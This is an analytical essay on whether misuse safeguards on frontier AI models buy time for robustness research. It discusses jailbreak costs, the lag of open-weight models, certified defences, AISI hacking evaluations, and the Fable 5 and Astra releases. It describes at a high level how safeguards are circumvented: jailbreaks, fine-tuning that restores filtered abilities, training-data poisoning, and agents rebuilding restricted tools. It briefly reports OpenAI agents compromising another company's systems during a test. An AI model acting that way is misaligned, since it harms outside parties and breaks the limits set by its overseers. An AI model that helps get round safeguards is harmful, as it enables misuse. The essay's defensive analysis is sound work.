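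A filtered model may also be able to use dangerous information it never learned, if a user supplies it or the model can look it up. The user still has to find the right information and know that it is right, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a much smaller one for an expert.

Filtering is less promising against hacking, which relies on ordinary coding skills. Tamper resistance could in principle help, but the methods so far fail within a few dozen steps.

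### Filtering models of proteins and viruses

Filtering has been less durable in biological models, which are trained on sequences of DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model, excluded data on viruses that infect humans from its training. Some of the harmful knowledge remained in the model anyway, and *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes how researchers restored the missing ability with 50 steps of fine-tuning, in less than an hour on a single high-end chip.

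The result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because the models learn different kinds of things. A language model often can't work out a fact it has never read, but living things share many patterns, which a biological model can learn from harmless examples. The two experiments also measured different abilities, so 50 steps and 10,000 steps can't be compared directly.

In October 2026 AISI published its own assessment of filtering in open-weight protein models. AISI found that filtering was effective and selective, removing the dangerous abilities without much harm to the rest, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Filtering may therefore protect against people who use a protein model as released, but not against those who know how to train one. A developer would still have good reason to filter, since it affects legitimate users little and stops the least skilled misusers.

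Developers can instead keep a dangerous biological tool private and give access only to vetted people. This works only if outsiders can't build the tool themselves. Scientists usually publish papers describing their tools, and turning a paper into working software used to take an expert. Righetti and colleagues warn that AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, could help people modify or build harmful biological tools and so get around the safeguards. Also in October 2026, AISI tested whether leading agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information.

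If an agent can reliably rebuild a restricted tool, the restriction protects only until someone persuades an agent to do so. A hosted agent could refuse, so its safeguards would also protect the restricted tool. That protection would last only until an open-weight agent could do the same job, so the time before attackers could rebuild even an unreleased biological tool would depend on how far open-weight models lag in programming ability. Attackers would still need the computing power and data to train the rebuilt tool, which could be a serious obstacle for the largest tools.

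### What an equal open-weight model does to the argument

Once an open-weight model matches a hosted one, the hosted model's safeguards no longer limit access to the capability, even if nobody can jailbreak it. After that, robustness research can protect people only if its methods survive fine-tuning and the developers of the leading open-weight models adopt them. Several of those developers now release models that barely refuse to help with hacking, although refusal training is an established technique. AISI says no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, though it thinks combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

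For hacking, the open-weight models in AISI's study cost less than the closed ones they matched. Attackers also don't need to own hardware, because they can rent it or use a company that hosts open-weight models. These facts weaken the argument that most misusers will stay with closed models because they are cheaper and easier to use. Infosecurity Magazine cites researchers at the security company Check Point who found large ARTEX campaigns running for a few hundred dollars, though the agents often failed and sometimes falsely reported success.

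A better reply is that the best hosted models remain stronger. In July 2026 they gained full control in about half the cases, while freely available models did so in none, and the best models have improved since. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated attack in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post. An attacker who needs that level of ability has to get past OpenAI's safeguards or wait for an unguarded model to match it. Safeguards on the strongest models are therefore worth having even if all weaker models are freely available, because defenders have had the least time to prepare for the newest abilities. But the lead lasts only months for each new capability, and robustness research may need years.

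Defenders of safeguards can also point out that most misusers are unskilled and don't look for the best option. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), citing The New York Times, notes that Boko Haram's militants have mostly used closed models, though they could have used open-weight ones. Cisco Talos studied the traces attackers left when using AI and found that novices could make malicious tools but had limited success, while advanced users achieved far more. A safeguard that turns away novices can thus prevent a lot of harm even when an equally capable model is available to download.

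That only works if the hosted models are well guarded. Cisco Talos also found that most of the attackers it studied got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. In a July 2026 paper on AI security policy, the security expert Eric Rescorla writes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical (Rescorla, 2026).

Novices also don't need to know which model has the weakest safeguards if someone else has already chosen one for them. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, and its users can copy a setup that already works. Novices may therefore start using open-weight models for hacking soon after experts do. They will probably take longer in biology, since no program can do the laboratory work for them.

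## Whether robustness research is catching up

The fourth premise is that robustness research advances fast enough to use the time safeguards provide. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as catching up, and there are at least three reasonable standards.

The strictest standard for catching up is a guarantee that no attack on the model will succeed. A looser standard is that finding a universal jailbreak takes more resources than any misuser has, so it hardly matters if one exists. The loosest is that the resources needed to break a model grow faster than the harm a break would allow, even if attackers still have enough to break it today.

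The trend in jailbreak costs can be misleading on its own, because the harm a jailbreak allows may grow faster. Suppose the cost doubles every six months and the harm doubles every four. After a year, a jailbreak costs four times as much but allows eight times the harm, so an attacker gets twice as much harm per dollar. If the two rates were swapped, harm per dollar would halve each year. That would be progress, but if the cost started out 100 times too low to deter anyone, it would take more than six years to become a deterrent.

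Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubt that anyone will achieve guaranteed robustness. The modest version of the argument, in which developers depend much less on classifiers, doesn't require a guarantee, but it does require that jailbreaking the model itself become too hard for most attackers before they get the dangerous capability some other way.

### The record in image recognition

Robustness research on neural networks began with images. In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that they could change a network's answer by altering its input in ways that made no difference to a person. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe what followed as a game of cat and mouse. Adversarial training stopped the simplest attacks, so researchers developed stronger ones, and when another defence stopped those, researchers broke it too. Each defence stopped particular attacks, so an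 attacker only had to find one that it didn't cover.

Many defences failed soon after publication. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and one partially. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 more, although their developers had mostly tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence.

Standard benchmarks have since made progress easier to measure. One of the most popular benchmarks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the changes are hard to see. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack.

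*Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces part of a public leaderboard for this test, including a 2020 model with a robust accuracy of 65.87%. By the end of 2023 the best models reached about 70%, a gain of roughly four percentage points in three years. This is slow progress on a problem much easier than stopping jailbreaks, since the attacker can change the image only slightly and the model has only ten possible answers.

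Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 models trained to resist these attacks with ordinary models of the same design. Every robust model was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the direct comparisons. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the robust models were only 26% to 64% accurate under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

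More computing power alone is unlikely to make models robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 238 training runs of image models, which researchers used to measure how robustness depends on model size and on the quantity and quality of the data. The results helped them match the previous best model with 20% less computing. But they predicted that, with current methods, training a single model to be as robust as people are would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. They concluded that the field needs better training algorithms and model designs.

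That weakens the argument that safeguards buy time, because it is much harder to estimate when someone will have a new idea than when developers will have enough computing power. If robustness needed only more computing power, developers could try to hold attackers off until they had it.

### What certified robustness proves

Because defences kept being broken, researchers have tried to prove that some attacks cannot work. For a given input, a certified defence calculates a distance and guarantees that no change smaller than that distance will alter the model's answer. Unlike an ordinary test, the guarantee also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has invented yet.

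One widely used method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins easily, a small change to the original can't overturn it. For changes measured as the straight-line distance between two images, the guaranteed distance is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of how often the winning answer comes up, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

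Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%. Then r is about 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only about 3 on the 0-to-255 scale before leaving the guaranteed region. (The guarantee is itself statistical, because the method estimates p₁ and p₂ from a sample.)

Cullen and colleagues argue that such certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the model misclassifies it, the wrong answer may still receive a certificate. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would receive a certificate every time, even though it would be useless.

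The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it measures. Rotating a picture slightly can alter every colour value greatly, so a certificate for small colour changes probably won't cover the rotation. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to look, which speeds up their search. They would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

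Language makes all this harder because two requests for the same dangerous information may have no words in common, so there is no obvious distance within which every harmful version of a request must lie. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that mathematical safety proofs assume that testing conditions match deployment conditions, and that nobody can yet scale these proofs to large models. Safeguards therefore could not plausibly provide enough time for researchers to develop a guarantee against jailbreaks.

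### Attack success on language models

The 2026 report says that progress on the worst-case robustness of general-purpose AI "has been slow". Worst-case robustness is how a model behaves on the input an attacker finds most effective. A model that resists 999 out of 1,000 attacks does very well on average, but its worst case is the one attack that works, and an attacker who finds that attack can reuse it.

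Average results have improved more. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection attacks succeed less often than they used to, though still at a relatively high rate. These attacks use inputs designed to make a model break its developer's rules. In developers' own tests of models released up to the summer of 2025, attackers who made ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. An attacker who made 50 attempts would then succeed at least once 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some targets are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures, but a model that looks fairly robust against one attempt can be quite weak against a persistent attacker.

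Adversarial training improves average-case robustness more easily than worst-case robustness because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. They have many examples, including more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from one public competition. Training on these may well stop similar attacks, but it is much less certain to stop new kinds.

In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that some evidence suggests safeguards are taking less effort to circumvent, relative to the effort of building and maintaining them. Their main example is that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant an unwanted behaviour, whatever the model's size. This is worrying, but it involves tampering with a model before release, so it is weak evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. AISI's tests suggest that jailbreaking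 the best-guarded systems now takes more effort than it used to.

### How attack and defence scale with computing power

A defence that works today may fail against an attacker with ten times the computing power, so researchers have begun to study what happens when both sides use more. Howe and colleagues did this for language models of various sizes and found that attackers had the advantage at every size. They saw some hope for defenders in the long run because larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist an attack, although each round of training takes more computing power.

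*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to make a model misbehave, rather than the usual success rate. It compares versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger versions resisted some kinds of attack better than others, in line with earlier findings that size alone doesn't consistently help. Using more computing helps the attacker significantly and predictably.

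*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to defend a model against attack. The researchers trained spam-detection models of different sizes against an automated attack. They counted all the computing used, including the search for attacks to train on, until the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time at two consecutive checks. The model's accuracy on ordinary messages also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

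Larger models needed less computing to reach the target, relative to the amount used in their original training. That is good news for companies building very large models, but the absolute amount can still rise steeply. If original training takes 100 times as much computing and the share needed for defence falls from 2% to 1%, the defence takes 50 times as much.

Robustness depended heavily on which attack the models were trained on. Models trained on the main attack met the target even against a stronger version of it, which ran for at least twice as long as any used in training. But when the researchers trained models on a different, weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target. Because jailbreakers keep inventing new attacks, the second result is more discouraging, even allowing for how much simpler a spam filter is than a chatbot.

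Developers can also use more compute each time a model answers. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggesting that models reliably become more robust when given more time to think before answering. Unlike extra training, thinking time can be adjusted after release, and it may become more effective as models get better at reasoning.

However, a company that doubles the thinking time for everyone pays for extra computing on millions of harmless questions, while attackers pay only for their own attempts. A sensible company would probably save the extra thinking for suspicious requests, just as Anthropic runs its more expensive classifier only on those. It would then need a cheap way to recognise suspicious requests, and attackers would try to fool that check.

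### Whether capable models are more robust

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' capability and their robustness. It compared their scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). If robustness came with capability, robustness research would need much less time to catch up. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

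A result from early 2025 seems to point the other way. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, tested specialised filters that companies can buy or download to screen requests to their chatbots. Their paper, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that the filters did worse than general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful.

The BELLS benchmark contains 990 plain requests, split equally among harmful, borderline and harmless, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with known jailbreaks. Half of a filter's score depends on avoiding false positives on plain requests. The other half depends equally on catching plain harmful requests and catching disguised ones.

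Some filters responded to the jailbreak format rather than the content of the request. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was wrapped in a jailbreak, but missed plain questions about making a bomb. Two of them caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories. General-purpose models were better at interpreting the requests, so greater capability did help with detection.

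But the same models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked, or refused ones that they classified as harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent in this way on about 30% of requests, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half.

This helps reconcile the two findings. A more capable model is better at identifying the purpose of a request, but it doesn't necessarily use that ability when it responds. Its developer has to train it to do so or run a second copy as a monitor. Robustness would then depend heavily on the developer's effort, as AISI found, even though greater capability makes better safeguards possible.

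The BELLS result is also weaker evidence about robustness than about understanding. The jailbreaks were of known types, and nobody designed them to fool a general-purpose model acting as a monitor. The classifiers that Anthropic and other leading developers use on their own models weren't available for testing. Having a large model check every request could also roughly double the cost of running a service, far more than Anthropic's latest classifiers add.

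### How fast capabilities are advancing

The more capable a model is, the more an attacker can gain by jailbreaking it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks one such capability, hacking, by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

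The estimate of 4.7 months is reasonably stable. Leaving out any single model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks are longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much further the model's abilities extend.

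AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Earlier simulations had contained a route for the attacker to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but in December AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

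| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to take control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about its defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

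The test was easier than AISI intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security adds that the network was small and untypical of modern companies, and that it had automatic protection but no security staff watching it and one important Windows defence turned off. The models' safeguards were also off. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company.

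It is still a large change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time on the same flawed network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second evaluator, Irregular, also found a jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite.

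GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities may not stay behind safeguards for long. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, expects open-weight models to match them during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between January and March 2027. That would leave robustness researchers only a few months to make a difference for this capability, and the history of the field gives little reason to expect a breakthrough in that time.

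### Why the growth rates can't be compared

One comparison makes robustness look far ahead of capabilities. In AISI's tests of biological safeguards, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, which is a doubling every 1.1 months. The length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about 2.4-fold in six months.

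The fortyfold figure depends heavily on the first model, which AISI's expert broke with a publicly known weakness. Here is how the doubling time would change if that model had required a new jailbreak, as the second one did:

| Time to find a new jailbreak for the first model | Increase to seven hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 42-fold | 1.1 months |
| 1 hour | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
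| 3 hours | 2.3-fold | 4.9 months |
| 7 hours | none | no growth |

If finding a new jailbreak had taken three hours, the apparent lead over capabilities would disappear. Two data points aren't enough to tell which row is right, especially since AISI chose them to illustrate progress.

A trend that fast would also be obvious by now. Another fortyfold increase over the next six months would have raised the time from seven hours to 280, or seven weeks of full-time work. Yet AISI needed about six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in the spring of 2026, and often only hours to break GPT-5.6 Sol's that summer. Those tests covered a different domain, so biological safeguards may have kept improving faster. But then the comparison is between progress in biological safeguards and progress in hacking, which doesn't show whether defenders are gaining in either domain.

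The units don't match either, because expert-hours measure work an attacker has to do once, while the length of a hacking task measures what a model can do repeatedly for anyone who gets past its safeguards. Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and needs seven hours to jailbreak a model that can break into company networks for $168 each. If the jailbreak lasts long enough to attack 100 networks, it adds only $14 to the cost of each attack. Making the jailbreak 40 times more expensive would raise that to $560, which might deter a vandal but probably not a gang expecting a large ransom.

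Harm doesn't have to grow in step with task length. An attacker may gain nothing from getting most of the way into a network, then gain control of all of it by getting a little further. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, so the value of a jailbreak to someone attacking such a network may have risen far more between the two models than a smooth trend would suggest.

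Experts still break every system, at prices many attackers could pay. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' example have up to $30,000, which would buy 150 hours of work at $200 an hour. To put a jailbreak beyond their budget, a developer would have to raise the time it takes from seven hours to more than 150. That would take about five months if the time doubled every 1.1 months, and about 21 months if it doubled every 4.7. A government's budget would be much harder to exceed.

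For a fair comparison, the same experts would have to attack every new model from each company in the same domain, and someone would have to estimate how much more harm each new model would allow. AISI is probably best placed to do this. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that the effort needed to jailbreak models is rising faster than the harm jailbreaks make possible, though it may be.

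### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI could change the pace of robustness research. Researchers have already automated parts of both attack and defence. A model that can invent and test ways to break into a hardened network might also be good at getting past a classifier, or at helping the classifier's designers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from automating their work. Attackers have one advantage because their success is easy to check. A program can try a jailbreak, see whether the model answers, and try again. A defence succeeds only if no practical attack works, and no quick test can confirm that. AI agents can make rapid progress when they get clear feedback, so they may become good at attack research sooner than at designing lasting defences.

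Developers have advantages too. They can attack their own models as often as they like, inspect the models' internal workings and repair what they find before release. Outsiders have to experiment on a live service, where suspicious requests may get them banned. If both sides use equally good AI, developers of hosted models will probably find most weaknesses first. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had several after OpenAI's long automated search.

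### Gains in the model and gains around it

Even where defenders are clearly gaining, the model itself may not be more robust. Anthropic's classifiers made its product much safer, but under the fourth premise this does not count as progress, because a developer who removed the classifiers would lose the whole gain.

Training may account for some of the improvement in biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute mentions OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. But the institute's experts attacked complete systems, so the time their attacks took doesn't show how much the training contributed.

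The best sign of progress in models themselves is GPT-6 Astra's higher refusal rate in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, where the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5% in one generation. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, though, an attacker would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI hasn't said how long an expert would need to jailbreak Astra if it had no other safeguards.

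That number would be a much better measure of the fourth premise than anything published so far. It would be fairly easy to obtain, because developers already give outside testers versions of their models with the safeguards off. Developers could leave the refusal training in place, switch off only the classifiers, and have the same experts attack each new model. The closest existing evidence is the institute's work on open-weight models, where an attacker can remove any classifiers. Its experts broke these models about as fast as they broke the worst-guarded commercial systems, although they had the added advantage that they could alter the open-weight models.

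## Whether safeguards also cost time

The fifth premise is that safeguards gain more time than they lose. Whether they gain any depends on what the developer would have done without them. Safeguards delay misuse if the developer would have released the same model unguarded. But if it would have kept the model private, they may bring misuse forward, because they made the developer willing to release it.

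Suppose a developer finishes a model in June. After the model is released with safeguards, an expert needs a month to find a usable jailbreak, and a novice never finds one. An equally capable open-weight model comes out in December.

| What the developer does | Expert gets access | Novice gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model unguarded in June | June | June |
| Releases it with safeguards in June | July | December |
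| Waits until September, then releases it with the same safeguards | October | December |
| Never releases it | December | December |

Compared with an unguarded release, safeguards delay the expert by one month and the novice by six. But the guarded release in June gives the expert access three months sooner than waiting until September would, and five months sooner than never releasing the model. The novice gets access in December in all three cases. A guarded release therefore loses time only against attackers who can break the safeguards or get a jailbreak from someone who has. If the developer had waited until September, robustness researchers would have had three more months to prepare for those attackers.

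### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain or defend important software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, in a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. It said it first needed better safeguards, which it would try out on a less dangerous model.

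Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced that about 150 organisations were being added to the project. Anthropic said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners, and said its safeguards were now robust enough for a general release.

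The two statements can be reconciled. On June 2 Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. It launched Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong but knew were imprecise, because it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Without those safeguards, Anthropic would probably have kept the model private for longer. It had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and it later said that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. By allowing an earlier release, the safeguards probably also gave skilled attackers an earlier chance to get at the model.

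The early release did little harm if nobody could break the safeguards in the meantime. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although Anthropic said at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. After the US government forced it to suspend Fable 5, Anthropic argued that its defences made the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use (statement reproduced in Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*). If so, the early release lost very little time. But this is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company says in the same statement that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

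A public release can also lose time through distillation, because competitors can try to train on the model's answers even if it has safeguards. Anthropic warned that distilling Fable 5 could spread nearly equal capabilities to models without safeguards, and it used a classifier to catch such attempts. If enough attempts succeeded, the open-weight lag would shrink. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened with Fable 5.

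### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI also held back a model until it had stronger safeguards. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that the model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the level that requires the strongest protections under its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

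By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's own rules required safeguards, so it would probably have kept Astra private for longer if it had judged its safeguards inadequate. It could have changed the rules, but a public release without safeguards seems unlikely. OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, therefore probably brought the public release forward.

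Between the August warning and the release four weeks later, OpenAI worked both on preventing misuse and on stopping the model from taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for, after its agents compromised another company's systems during a test. Even a developer with perfect safeguards against misuse might have needed some of that time.

Both companies could also have stopped at a restricted release, giving the model only to vetted defenders. That would have kept it from most attackers while still reaching the defenders with the best claim to it. Most of the extra benefit of a general release is in ordinary work such as programming and research, which is valuable but does little to buy time against misuse.

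### False positives and the safety margin

A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so its developer has to decide which mistakes to prefer. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

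| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | testing a company's defences by attacking them | block, until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging or analysing security logs | allow, though the margin catches some |

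The margin also makes the safeguards harder to break. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may get only the harmless answers inside the margin. If Anthropic narrowed the margin to please its users, the same jailbreak might produce harmful ones.

At launch, the classifiers switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those switches were correct, but the great majority probably involved people who meant no harm. In a million sessions, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 switches. Even if one session in every 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse and the classifiers caught them all, those 1,000 attempts would account for only 2% of the switches.

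Biology users lost the most, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch. In August Anthropic cut biology-related switches by about 85%, but it still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. It acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

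OpenAI expected similar problems with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. It said they could interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks and even work with no obvious connection to hacking.

These false positives count as lost time here if they slow down people who are making misuse less damaging, such as vaccine researchers or network defenders. Some of these people certainly had requests blocked, but how much this slowed them is unknown. The loss may be modest, because when Fable 5 blocks a request, the user still gets an answer from a fairly capable model.

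The safeguards also interfere with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in tests affected by the safeguards. Outsiders who can't measure the underlying model's capabilities will find it harder to judge how much harm a jailbreak would allow.

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing leading language models, and at first users couldn't see when this happened. Fortune (2026) reports that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible. Of all the limits on Fable 5, these could affect the fourth premise most directly, because robustness research is research on language models. But nobody seems to have measured whether the restrictions have delayed any robustness project.

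### Whether safeguards take resources from robustness research

Anthropic says it doubled its cybersecurity safeguards group before Fable 5's launch by moving staff from "various teams", but it doesn't say how many people moved or what they had been working on. If the group grew from 20 people to 40, the other teams lost 20 person-months of work for each month the transfers lasted, and if it grew from 100 to 200, they lost 100. Either loss would matter to this premise only if some of those people would otherwise have been working on robust models.

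After the suspension, Anthropic also promised the US government dedicated teams for joint research, a significant amount of computing power and help from its own red-teaming experts. People who can find weaknesses in a safeguard could often help make a model robust too, so safeguard work and robustness research probably compete for staff.

Safeguards may also use up computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all of Astra's use of outside tools "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. That monitoring is also meant to catch Astra misbehaving on its own, so OpenAI might need it even if no user tried to misuse the model. Anthropic's latest classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs.

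Neither company seems to publish what it spends on safeguards and on making models robust. The claim that safeguards displace robustness research is therefore plausible but unproven.

Work on safeguards can also help robustness research by supplying it with real attacks. OpenAI concentrated on the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, then put more effort into training the model itself for Astra, whose refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks rose sharply. OpenAI uses jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that new models resist them. So its work on outer safeguards didn't prevent progress on the model, and probably helped somewhat. OpenAI doesn't say how much the jailbreaks it had collected contributed to its new training techniques.

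Anthropic has limited this kind of reuse by promising not to train new Claude models on the Fable 5 traffic it keeps for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Its researchers can still study the attacks and write similar examples for training, which may work almost as well. In the statement Davison reproduced, Anthropic said the retention policy carried "real costs for us with customers". These business costs take time from research only if they leave less money for it.

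Deadlines probably push companies towards safeguards around the model, because those are easier to finish on time than solving an open research problem. Anthropic (2026), in a blog post about its safety policy, says that having to meet the policy's standard for chemical and biological risks led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. But without the deadline, the company might have spent the money on making models more capable.

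### Willingness to pause

Safeguards could take away far more time if confidence in them made companies less willing to pause. People who suspect this can point to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the new version.

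The reasons Anthropic gave suggest that overconfidence was not the cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its blog post, Anthropic also said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest protections alone.

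Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause if it lacked safeguards is poor evidence that safeguards had made it complacent. A company that felt sure of its safeguards would have had little need to drop that promise. Anthropic may have had commercial motives that it didn't mention, but those wouldn't show complacency about safeguards either.

Anthropic still says in version 3.0 that it will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could double the pace of AI progress, so these promises wouldn't necessarily cover a model that was only very good at hacking.

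Two months after the change, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public anyway. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August and described its approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Both companies were evidently still willing to delay a product. But both ended the delay once they judged their safeguards good enough, which is direct evidence that safeguards shorten pauses. The claim that safeguards make companies less willing to begin a pause is conjecture.

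Outsiders can't easily hold companies to a pause in any case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' safety policies before Anthropic's change and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which the paper warns could let standards slip across the industry.

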